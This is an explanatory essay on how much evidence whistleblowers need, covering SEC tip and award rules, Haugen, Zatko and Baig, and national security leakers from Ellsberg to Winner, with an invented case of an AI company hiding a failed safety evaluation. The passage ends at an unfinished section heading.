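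An employee who spends a year assembling a complete file may end up with a less useful tip. The SEC encourages early reports partly because evidence becomes harder to obtain over time. It reduced eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblowers had delayed unreasonably, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It also refused to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that refusal, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

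### Crime, privilege and attempts to silence tipsters

Under the SEC's (2011) whistleblower programme rules, information does not count towards an award if a US court determines that the tipster obtained it in a way that violated federal or state criminal law. Neither an employer's accusation of theft nor a breach of a confidentiality agreement is enough to exclude it. The exclusion applies only to the award and does not forbid the SEC to use the information.

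Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications about legal advice it sought or received. Information from them generally does not count towards an award, unless the rules of professional conduct allow a lawyer to disclose it or the company has given up the privilege. On the tip form, the tipster must identify anything that came from a lawyer, or from a conversation with a lawyer present, "with as much particularity as possible". Staff can then set it aside before an investigator reads it. Otherwise, the company could later argue that investigators built their case on its legal advice.

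This could easily arise in the invented case, because a company lawyer may have joined the message thread about the failed evaluation to advise on the announcement. The employee would do better to tell the SEC that the thread exists and when the lawyer joined it, without including the text of the messages.

The award rules also usually exclude information that compliance staff and internal auditors learn in those roles. People in these jobs can still qualify in some circumstances, for example if 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally.

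Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form for witnesses in its internal investigations. The form threatened them with discipline if they discussed the investigation without the legal department's approval. The SEC penalized KBR for the wording alone, as it did not know of anyone whom the company had stopped from reporting.

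The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

Rule 21F-17 protects communication but does not mention copying or keeping files, so a company could still object to a whistleblower copying them. It could hardly object to a tip that only describes the documents and their location.

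### What the annual figures leave out

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Including complaints and referrals from other sources, it received a record 53,753 submissions that year, according to Orrick (2026), or more than 200 per working day. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275.

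The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal year 2026, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. By August, when the year's total was $88 million, nearly 90 percent of it had gone to three people, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

In 2025, the SEC made fewer than one award for every 500 tips, but this ratio doesn't measure how many tips were good, because an award usually comes years after the tip. A whistleblower who reports a small fraud precisely and accurately also gets nothing, because the sanctions have to exceed $1 million. Even above that threshold, the SEC pays only if it collects some of the money. One whistleblower in the 2025 report explained complicated transactions to staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas.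 The SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

The number of cases is no better a guide. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or orders (SEC, 2026). Many of the rest probably began with tips from earlier years or without a tip. The annual tip totals also don't separate tips with documents from tips without them, so they can't show whether attaching files improves a tip's chances. They do show how many submissions compete for attention, which is a good reason to put the central allegation in the first few lines.

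### Whether whistleblowers change the outcome

Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched employees' allegations in US government records with enforcement actions over false financial statements. They then compared the actions that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. Whistleblower involvement was associated with larger fines for companies and employees, longer prison sentences for executives and a quicker start to enforcement proceedings. In an earlier draft, they estimated the differences at roughly $90 million in fines for companies, more than $50 million in fines for employees and a little over two years in prison for executives.

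These differences are large, but whistleblowers may not have caused all of them. Employees are probably more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have attracted heavier penalties anyway. Call and colleagues adjusted for observable differences between cases, but no adjustment can fully account for how serious a fraud looked to insiders. Their data also mostly predate the SEC's award programme, which began in 2011, and include only misconduct that led to enforcement, so they can't be used to estimate how many tips led to no action.

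The study is decent evidence that insiders help regulators, but its main limitation for an employee deciding what to copy is that it doesn't test whether taking more documents helps more. It compares cases with whistleblowers to cases without them, so an insider who explains a transaction over the phone counts the same as one who delivers a box of files.

### Proof and leads

Some tips contain the evidence that would prove the case, while others tell an investigator whom to question, which records to demand and what a truthful answer would reveal. The SEC rewards both. Its annual report lists identifying witnesses and documents as assistance that can increase an award. In one case where several whistleblowers shared about $12 million, SEC staff relied heavily on their "leads and assistance".

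A large collection of files can be less useful than a specific lead. An investigator who receives something like Cafasso's eleven gigabytes has to work out what the allegation is as well as find the evidence for it.

A detailed tip can also fail because nobody checks it properly. In 2005, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst with no inside documents, sent the SEC a memo listing about thirty signs that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The SEC's inspector general concluded in 2009 that the agency had received more than enough detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation. Staff had opened inquiries but never verified Madoff's reported trades with an independent third party. Doing so would have exposed him, because he wasn't making those trades. More documents from Markopolos might not have helped, since staff didn't use the means they already had to test his claim.

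An agency has to do more work with a lead than with a copy, so a copy is still more useful when the company could quietly alter the original or when the case depends on the exact wording of a message.

### How a nuclear regulator handles allegations

Safety regulators can often act on less evidence than the SEC, because they can inspect the danger directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, defines an "allegation" as any unproven assertion of impropriety or inadequacy in the activities it regulates. The person making the allegation does not have to prove it or show that anyone broke a particular rule. Staff ask what happened, when and where, who was involved, who else saw it, which records they could check and how it affects safety.

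Under the NRC's allegation procedures, a review board normally meets within 30 days after the agency receives the concern to decide how to respond. The board can send inspectors, ask the agency's investigators to look into deliberate wrongdoing, or request information from the plant's operator. Before requesting information from the operator, it considers whether the request could identify the person who raised the concern and whether the managers under suspicion would be investigating themselves.

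The NRC also stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, who have access to equipment and records. If a welder reports that a particular weld on a particular pipe is defective, an inspector can examine it. The welder does not need to copy the plant's engineering drawings, which would be weaker evidence than the weld itself.

The SEC rarely has anything like the weld to examine. It usually has to establish what people knew when they made a statement, which depends on messages, drafts and memories. A regulator looking into a failed AI evaluation might need both kinds of evidence. It may still be able to test the model, but only records and witnesses can show that managers knew the model had failed.

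### Rewriting a vague tip

Suppose the employee in the invented case sends the SEC this message:

> My company is lying about AI safety. Its new model is extremely dangerous and the bosses are covering it up. Please investigate before someone gets hurt.

This could be entirely true and still lead nowhere, because staff cannot tell which statement was false or whether investors relied on it. The employee could instead write the following, without attaching a file:

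> On 4 May 2026, Norvane AI announced that its Heron 3 model had passed every dangerous-capability evaluation. But on 21 April, the model had failed one by scoring above the limit for biological-weapons risk in Norvane's published safety policy. Norvane repeated the false claim to investors in a $2 billion share sale that closed on 20 May. Ruth Keller ran the test, and the evaluation team keeps the final report, EV-0417, in its shared folder. Martin Doyle, the chief safety officer, received the report on 24 April and approved the announcement on 2 May. I know this because I work on the evaluation team and attended the 24 April meeting at which Doyle discussed the result. Please request the report, its edit history, and the messages between Keller and Doyle from 21 April to 4 May. Norvane automatically deletes messages after 180 days. A company lawyer joined their thread on 29 April, so parts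 of it may be privileged. If Norvane replies that the test was faulty, please ask whether anyone repeated it before the announcement. As far as I know, nobody did. I have not copied any documents.

The second version connects a public statement to a contrary result and to a sale of shares, which gives the SEC a reason to treat the matter as possible securities fraud. An investigator could question Keller and Doyle separately and compare their answers with the report. The deletion date shows how soon staff need to send a preservation request. None of this requires the prompts from the test, the model's answers or the evaluation code.

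The extra detail makes the employee easier to identify, since few people will have attended that meeting. Leaving the meeting out would reduce the risk but remove the best evidence that the employee has first-hand knowledge. As a compromise, the employee could file anonymously through a lawyer and ask the SEC to treat the meeting as identifying information, which the tip form allows.

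## What did the Haugen and Zatko disclosures achieve with different amounts of evidence?

The rewritten tip about Norvane contains no files. Two former employees of social media companies sent the SEC much more material, though in very different amounts. Frances Haugen photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. Peiter Zatko, who had run security at Twitter, relied mainly on an 84-page written account in July 2022.

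### How Haugen collected the files

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. Staff discussed research and plans on an internal version of Facebook called Workplace, where a large share of employees could open most of the documents she took. While working from home during the pandemic, she photographed her screen with a phone because downloads or screenshots were more likely to arouse suspicion. Her legal team gave this account in The Washington Post's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021).

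Haugen contacted Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, when Facebook dissolved her team after the 2020 election. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) is a transcript of a public conversation in which the two recalled her last weeks at the company. Horwitz visited her in Puerto Rico and asked questions while she searched systems that had little to do with her job. For example, she found a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, although she had never worked on Instagram.

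Haugen gave two reasons for taking so much material. She told CBS News' *Whistleblower* that she needed enough "that no one can question that this is real", and she told Horwitz that she wanted history to have a proper record. The first reason could have helped her under a necessity test. The second goes well beyond revealing a breach, and Facebook could have used it to argue that much of the material was unnecessary. Facebook does not appear to have sued her, so no court had to decide whether she took more than she needed.

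Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, said that federal law prevents companies from forbidding employees to share internal documents with the SEC. This is a generous reading of SEC Rule 21F-17, which doesn't mention copying. Even on that reading, the rule would not have covered the documents she gave the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Who received which version

Estimates of the size of Haugen's collection vary with the unit. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, counts more than 1,300 documents. *FBarchive*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that a Harvard laboratory received roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents. One document could be a long slideshow or comment thread, and Harvard may not have received everything.

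Cameron and Wodinsky's *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It’s a Lot* reported that the SEC got unredacted copies of Haugen's documents. Her lawyers removed the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees from the copies for Congress. A consortium of 17 American news organizations obtained the redacted version, and a group of European outlets had access to the same documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the ‘Facebook Papers’?* (2021).

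These redactions were not enough for general publication. Alex Kantrowitz, a newsletter writer in the consortium, wanted the public to have the documents but called them "poorly redacted" in Nieman Lab's *I’m in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let’s dissolve it* (2021). He also thought some of the documents raised national security issues.

The news site Gizmodo recruited six outside experts to help it review the files, and published them in batches between April 2022 and June 2023. The group held back personal details and tried to limit harm from revealing how Facebook fights sex trafficking and voter manipulation. Harvard opened its archive to registered users in October 2023, after removing the names of ordinary employees but not those of executives. Haugen had gathered the material within months, but preparing much of it for the public took about two years.

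### Eight short complaints

Haugen's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Each compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research and alleged that the company had misled investors. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, which published them, they concerned:

- **The 2020 election and the Capitol attack:** Facebook hid its role in spreading misinformation and extremism. In an internal test, new accounts that followed mainstream conservative pages began receiving conspiracy recommendations within two days.
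- **Hate speech:** the company removed far less than it implied, by one internal estimate under 5 percent.
- **Teenagers:** Zuckerberg misled Congress about harm to children, although internal research linked Instagram to worse body image in one in three teenage girls.
- **Human trafficking:** Facebook knew in 2019 that traffickers were using its platforms for domestic servitude.
- **Ranking:** a change that Facebook presented as promoting "meaningful social interactions" also promoted divisive content.
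- **Famous users:** a programme called XCheck shielded them from rules that Facebook said applied equally.
- **Other languages:** weak moderation outside English contributed to ethnic violence.
- **Audience figures:** Facebook overstated its reach to advertisers by counting people with several accounts more than once.

The complaint about children was five pages long, according to the law website Just Security. SEC staff could therefore understand the allegation in a few minutes and turn to the files for proof. In February 2022, Gizmodo reported on two more complaints, about misinformation on Covid-19 and climate change.

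In its replies to CBS, Facebook disputed what the documents meant but did not call them fake. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, answered the hate speech complaint by saying that the prevalence of hate speech on the platform was down to 0.05 percent. That figure and the complaint's could both be true, because a platform can have little hate speech overall and still remove only a small share of it. Instagram replied that, on 11 of 12 measures of well-being, more of the struggling girls said the app helped than said it made things worse. Those results also came from Facebook's research, and outsiders could test Instagram's claim only because they had more than the three figures quoted in the complaint.

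### What followed Haugen's disclosure

Facebook itself made the quickest change when it postponed a version of Instagram for younger children in late September 2021, two weeks after the *Journal* began publishing. The articles probably influenced the timing, but state attorneys general had already urged Facebook in May to drop the plan.

Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. In her opening statement, quoted by Hendrix (2021) in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*, she asked Congress to act. Lawmakers also questioned Instagram's chief executive about the documents. The disclosure clearly led to these hearings, but when Haugen and Horwitz spoke in December 2022, Congress had still not passed a bill to give researchers access to platforms' data.

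The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, before Haugen had copied anything, though she has said she is proud that Europe passed whistleblower laws as a result of what she did. The European Commission had also proposed the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, in December 2020. Her evidence did not start that process, but it may have strengthened support for the law.

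The SEC would not tell CBS whether it was investigating, and no penalty based on Haugen's complaints appears to have become public. Investors have got further. An Ohio public pension fund sued Meta (formerly Facebook) in 2021 over its statements about harms from its platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of the case continue. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the surviving claims concern whether Meta applied its content rules consistently and how Instagram affects young people. Haugen's complaints about XCheck and teenagers covered the same subjects, but the judge had not yet decided whether Meta's statements were false.

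Meta went on trial in Oakland in August 2026 over social media addiction. Arturo Béjar, another former employee, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Because the trial drew on evidence from other insiders, its result is a poor measure of what Haugen's files achieved alone.

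### Zatko's written account

Twitter hired Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", in November 2020 after a serious breach of its systems. He joined the senior executive team and was responsible for information security and privacy. The new chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022.

That July, his lawyers sent Whistleblower Aid's *Protected Disclosures of Federal Trade Commission Act* to the SEC, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The main document was 84 pages long, or about 200 with exhibits. Congressional committees received a redacted version. A senior Democratic aide gave a copy to the press, according to The Washington Post. Reporters had also obtained the version of Haugen's files that her lawyers prepared for Congress, so a whistleblower would be wise to redact a congressional copy as if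 journalists will read it.

Zatko alleged that Twitter had broken an earlier FTC settlement that required a comprehensive security programme and regular independent audits, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also accused Agrawal of lying about bots (automated accounts). According to Fortune (2022), Zatko claimed that the company could not count them accurately and had no interest in doing so.

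Zatko's exhibits included internal emails, but, as Time pointed out, he released far fewer documents than Haugen. Readers of her files could see what Facebook's own safety teams had written, while much of Zatko's case depended on what he had seen and heard as an executive. The allegation that managers had no interest in counting bots is especially hard to prove with documents because it concerns their motives.

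In a statement published by CNN (2022), Twitter called Zatko's account a "false narrative" that lacked important context, and criticized his "opportunistic timing". A person familiar with his time at Twitter said the company had already investigated his security claims and found them "sensationalistic and without merit", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Twitter also said it removed more than a million spam accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many remained.

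### What followed Zatko's disclosure

By August 2022, the FTC was reviewing Zatko's claims, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post. CNN reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee was taking them seriously. Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September. The FTC had been interested in Twitter long before he complained, and Twitter had already agreed in May to pay a $150 million penalty for using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising. No FTC penalty based on his complaint appears to have become public.

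Zatko's effect on a private lawsuit is easier to trace. In July, Elon Musk had tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter, partly by disputing its bot figures, and Twitter had sued to make him complete it. After Zatko's allegations became public, the Delaware judge let Musk add them to his case but refused to delay the trial. Musk bought the company in October at the original price, so the court never ruled on whether Zatko was right. Musk then dismissed much of the staff, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later scrutiny of Twitter's security was due to Zatko.

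### Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig became head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in February 2021. He came to believe that WhatsApp's security failures broke a 2020 FTC privacy order. Among other things, the order allows only employees with a business need to access stored user data. The *Complaint* (2025), filed by his lawyers, Wilmer Harris and Amanda Johnson, alleges that hackers were locking about 500,000 people out of their WhatsApp accounts every day. It also alleges that a manager ordered the deletion of a report on weak defences against scraping, the automated collection of user data, because the report would make his team "look bad to leadership".

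Baig told Zuckerberg that he had sent the SEC a tip form. Less than two months later, in February 2025, Meta told him he would lose his job for poor performance. His court complaint takes up 20 pages of a 115-page filing. The first exhibit is his earlier complaint to the Labor Department, so the filing's length is a poor guide to how many internal records support the court complaint.

Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit in March 2026 but left him free to try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported securities violations or fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). His reports were not protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because they did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. She did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure. More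 screenshots of hacked accounts would not have helped, because the suit failed to connect the security failures to the law he relied on.

Meta later asked the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of the complaint. It argued that Baig still had not shown that the managers who allegedly retaliated against him knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Telling the chief executive does not prove that a direct manager knew, so a dated record of who received each report can matter as much as technical evidence.

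A separate suit against WhatsApp failed in July 2026 for a different reason. Customers cited unnamed whistleblowers to claim that Meta could read their encrypted messages, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because they had not explained how the whistleblowers would know this, according to the National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026). She did not call the suit frivolous and gave the customers time to refile, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*. Baig and Zatko could at least point to their jobs as the source of their knowledge.

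### Comparing the cases

| | Haugen | Zatko | Baig |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Product manager | Executive in charge of security | Head of security at WhatsApp |
| **Volume** | Tens of thousands of pages | About 200 pages with exhibits | 115-page court filing |
| **Technical detail** | Experiments, user research, ranking and moderation methods | Security practices and bot counts | Account takeovers, scraping and access to user data |
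| **Company's main reply** | The research did not support the allegations | The account was false and lacked context | He performed poorly, and the law did not protect his reports |
| **Main risk to others** | Exposing users, junior staff and methods for fighting abuse | Revealing weaknesses to attackers | Revealing weaknesses to attackers |

Three cases can't show how much evidence an employee needs. The companies, allegations and laws differed, and Haugen also had a newspaper series, a television interview and a Senate hearing within about a month. All three cases became famous, so they provide no evidence about complaints that failed without publicity. They do show that a huge collection of authentic documents doesn't guarantee a penalty, and that a regulator may take up a complaint that rests largely on one person's account.

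Zatko disclosed fewer documents than Haugen, but his seniority partly made up for this. He could describe decisions that staff may never have written down, and agencies had good reason to hear from the person who had been in charge of security. His seniority also made it easier for Twitter to question his judgement and his motives for speaking after it had fired him. Haugen was much less senior, but her credibility mattered less because Facebook's researchers had written the most damaging passages in her documents.

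That advantage came more from the kind of documents Haugen had than from their number. A few complete studies could have supported the complaint about teenagers. The rest of the collection let her make many other allegations and gave researchers a lasting archive, but it also put more people's privacy at risk and created years of redaction work. Her case doesn't give an employee with one allegation a good reason to copy everything within reach.

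The employee who knows about the failed AI evaluation has evidence more like Haugen's than Zatko's, because the company's own testers wrote the report. The company might still reply, as Instagram did, that the employee picked out one bad result. The employee should include the complete table of scores and the threshold for passing, even if some scores favour the company. This adds a page or two to the disclosure and does not require the test prompts or the model's answers.

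## Does it matter whether a national security leak is bulk or targeted?

Haugen's collection was large for a company insider. Some Americans who leaked government secrets handed over far more, while another went to prison for leaking a single report. In a bulk disclosure, a person hands over a large collection of files without checking each one for relevance, whereas a targeted disclosure includes only files chosen because they show the wrongdoing. The four best-known American cases include both kinds, and also one very large leak by a man who had read all of it.

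### Ellsberg and the volumes he held back

Daniel Ellsberg was a RAND analyst who had helped write a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. Starting in September 1969, he took volumes from his office safe, photocopied them at night in an advertising agency and returned them the next working day, according to his testimony in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*. The main study filled 43 volumes and 7,000 pages. Four more volumes, totaling 800 pages, covered diplomacy, and Ellsberg kept those from the press, as Prados (2011) notes in *National Archives NARA Releases Pentagon Papers*. He gave one copy of them to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. University of Texas Press, which later published them, says he conceded they were especially sensitive.

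Several senators declined to release the study. In March 1971, Ellsberg let Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter, read it and take notes but not copy it. Sheehan copied it anyway while Ellsberg was out of town, according to *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*. Ellsberg had expected to lose control of the study once he gave the newspaper a copy, but he lost control before he had agreed to give it one.

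The Pentagon Papers showed that officials had misled the public about the Vietnam War for two decades. The government told the Supreme Court that publication would expose secrets, but the Court let the newspapers continue publishing. Prados reports that researchers later compared the government's claims with the text and found them "exceedingly thin even in 1971". A judge dismissed the criminal charges against Ellsberg in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office, so no jury decided whether his care in selecting the material made any difference.

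### Manning's choices and Manning's databases

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent both selected items and entire databases to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She described these disclosures in a statement to a military court, which O'Brien (2013) transcribed in *Transcript*. One selected item was a video of an American aircrew killing two Reuters employees and firing on a van that had stopped to help the wounded. She included the military's rules of engagement from the period, which would help viewers judge the crew's conduct.

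She also sent a small file on 15 people whom Iraqi police had detained for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature. An interpreter had found that the text was a scholarly critique of the prime minister. Her contact at WikiLeaks said the site needed more information to confirm the event, and it did not publish the file. Unlike a website, a regulator could have questioned the police or the interpreter.

The databases Manning copied were much larger. They contained incident reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, assessments of Guantánamo detainees, and State Department cables, which a program downloaded in the background while she worked. She told the court that the cables were the only documents she was "not absolutely certain" could not harm the United States. Her confidence about the rest is hard to accept, since there were nearly half a million incident reports alone.

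She told WikiLeaks in a note that the incident reports had been stripped of anything that would identify sources. But in 2011 a Defense Department task force concluded that the Afghan reports could cause "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population, according to BuzzFeed News, although it expected no significant effect on American operations there. The task force was estimating possible harm, not counting people hurt, and more than half of its report remains secret.

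A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years for six Espionage Act violations and 14 other offences, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). President Obama commuted the sentence, and she left prison in 2017 after about seven years in custody.

### Snowden's use of journalists

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large archive in 2013 and left them to decide what to publish. He said he had "carefully evaluated every single document" he disclosed. Hot Air's *How many documents did Edward Snowden take* (2013) questioned this claim. If he gave them 50,000 documents, reading each for one minute would have taken about five months of full-time work. He had sorted the files into folders, but sorting is a much weaker check than reading.

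Journalists could take years to select material and ask officials about possible harm, but they could also misread technical material. The first articles on PRISM, a programme for collecting internet communications, reported that the NSA had direct access to technology companies' systems, a phrase that came from a slide. According to the slide's speaker's notes, access depended on the companies. A federal oversight board later confirmed that the government sent the companies particular identifiers, such as email addresses, and compelled them to hand over the messages.

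The first document the journalists published was a secret court order for Verizon's telephone records. Two federal appeals courts later found that the collection programme behind it exceeded what the law allowed, and Snowden's disclosures led Congress to stop the NSA storing the records, according to NBC News' *House Committee*. Leaking that order alone might have achieved much of this reform.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) alleged that Snowden's leak did "tremendous damage" and said that most of the documents had nothing to do with individual privacy. Outsiders can't check much of the damage claim. The Intercept (2016) reported that the committee still withheld 13 "high risk" consequences when it released more of its review that December. Federal prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in 2013, but he flew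 to Russia and avoided a trial.

### Winner's single report

In 2017, Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, printed one classified report and mailed it to The Intercept. It described Russian attempts to hack a supplier of American voting software and local election officials. The report revealed a danger that the government had not fully explained to the public, but it showed no obvious wrongdoing by the NSA.

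Winner pleaded guilty under a plea agreement included in the Knight Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act*, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Prosecutors said the leak had caused grave damage, but because of her plea they never had to prove their case to a jury.

### Taken, handed over and published

| | Ellsberg | Manning | Snowden | Winner |
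|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taken** | About 7,800 pages | More than 700,000 documents | 1.5 million documents, by the House committee's count | One report |
| **Given to the press or WikiLeaks** | About 7,000 pages | Nearly all | 50,000 to 200,000 documents, by the NSA director's estimate | One report |
| **Published** | Newspaper excerpts, then most of the study as a book | Most | More than 1,200 documents in full or part, plus about 2,100 issues of an NSA newsletter | Most of the report |
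| **Who selected** | Ellsberg, then editors | Manning for a few items, WikiLeaks for the databases | Mainly journalists | Winner |

The figures for Snowden's leak cause the most confusion. The NSA told CBS that he had stolen 1.7 million documents, given journalists 200,000 and kept access to the other 1.5 million, according to Business Insider's *NSA*. The House committee put the total he removed at 1.5 million. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, later said that nobody really knew what Snowden had taken, in an interview quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2014). His October 2013 estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 documents, reported by Avrupa Times, covered only those Snowden had shared with reporters.

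A critic who says Snowden "leaked 1.7 million documents" is treating the highest estimate of what he took as the number he passed on. Counting only the published documents, as a defender might, understates the risk, because every unpublished copy could also leak if whoever held it failed to keep it secure.

### Why one document can bring prison

Section 793(e) of the Espionage Act, the main provision used in these cases, makes it a crime for a person with unauthorized possession of material "relating to the national defense" to wilfully give it to anyone not entitled to receive it, or to wilfully keep it instead of returning it to the proper official. If the material is information rather than a document or object, the person must also have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help any foreign nation. The section, as it appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Chelsea Manning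 Loses Wikileaks First Amendment Appeal*, has no minimum quantity and no exception for exposing wrongdoing.

The jury therefore does not have to decide whether a defendant took only what they needed. At Ellsberg's trial, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers. The prosecutor objected that his reasons were immaterial, and the judge agreed. Ellsberg could still testify that he believed "not a page" could injure the national defence, because the possibility of injury was part of the charge.

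Constitutional arguments have also failed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argued in Manning's appeal that a law that rules out a public interest defence violates the Constitution. In 2018 an Army appeals court held that Manning had no First Amendment right to disclose the files. It relied on a 1988 ruling against Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence employee who had given classified satellite photographs to a magazine.

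The amount can still affect the prison sentence, as the gap between Manning's 35 years and Winner's five suggests, though Manning also faced many more charges. Who receives the material matters more. The House committee noted that intelligence workers may lawfully take evidence of illegal activity to Congress or other oversight officials, with legal protections if they do. Winner went to prison for leaking a report that she could have taken to a congressional intelligence committee instead.

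### Necessity in Canada and in the Tshwane Principles

Section 15 of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (2019) lets some defendants avoid conviction by showing that they acted in the public interest. They must first show that their purpose was to reveal an offence that they reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. The court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy, using seven factors. The first is whether the person disclosed "no more than is reasonably necessary" to reveal or prevent the offence. The others include the seriousness of the offence, the harm risked and the alternatives available.

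The defence covers only two offences, both concerned with revealing especially sensitive operational information. Unless the disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm, the person must already have taken the concern to the head of their department or the Deputy Attorney General and then, if nobody replied in a reasonable time, to an independent review agency. They must give these officials "all relevant information" they have, so the limit on quantity applies only when they disclose to anyone else.

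A Canadian court would probably not have reached the question of how much any of the four Americans leaked. The report Winner leaked did not reveal an offence by an official. Ellsberg approached senators rather than the head of his department. The House committee found no evidence that Snowden had formally raised his concerns with any oversight official, though he says he told several people at the NSA.

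The Tshwane Principles would give them a better chance. The Principles' public interest defence also counts the amount disclosed as one factor, but it does not require the person to reveal a crime, so Winner could argue that voters and election officials needed to know about the hacking. Principle 46 goes further, recommending no criminal penalties for officials who disclose information to the public. If a country keeps such penalties, they should cover only narrow categories of information, require a real risk of significant harm and be proportionate to the harm caused. But an American defendant can't rely on these recommendations.

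Neither text expressly settles whether a court should measure the extent of Snowden's disclosure by the documents he gave to journalists or by the far smaller number they published. The Canadian offences consist of communicating information, so a Canadian judge would presumably count everything he handed over. The Tshwane wording on disclosures "to the public" leaves more room to count only the published documents.

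### When the evidence is a pattern

People who hand over files they have not read cannot know whom those files endanger. They also depend on every recipient to keep the files secure. Newspapers first published only selected, redacted cables from Manning's collection, but the full unredacted set became public in 2011, after an encrypted copy had spread online and a book had printed the password. Even unpublished files are expensive for the government, because it has to assume that an adversary may have them. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents in Snowden's case, and the House committee put the government's costs at hundreds of millions of dollars by 2016.

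The best defense of a bulk leak is that some wrongdoing is visible only across many files. *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress* reports that in December 1970, Senator William Fulbright asked Ellsberg for one revelation that would make a big splash. Ellsberg answered that no single page was very important. The papers mattered because they showed that officials had repeatedly expected failure, escalated the war and deceived the public. A reader might need a thousand pages, covering several periods, to see that pattern.

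The need to show a pattern is a good argument for disclosing many documents, but a weaker one for disclosing them without selection. Ellsberg leaked a finished study of one subject, and he could leave out the diplomatic volumes without hiding the pattern. Manning's cables covered many countries and unrelated subjects. She thought diplomacy should be more open in general, and that reason would justify publishing any number of cables.

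Her incident reports fit the argument better. She hoped that different groups would analyse them over a long period. The Defense Department's task force found that they contained details of civilian casualties that the government had not disclosed. Anyone counting deaths needs the full series, because a leaker who selects the reports can make the total look high or low. But the count requires dates, places and numbers of dead, not the names of informants.

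Snowden's files contain an even clearer example. *The Washington Post* studied about 160,000 intercepted conversations from his archive and found that nine in ten account holders were not the intended targets. Ten conversations could not have established that proportion. But the full set consisted largely of the private messages of the people whose privacy was at stake, and the newspaper could report the proportion without printing all of them. When only complete records can show a pattern, it may therefore be justified to give them to a few capable analysts and publish only the results.

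### What carries over to company secrets

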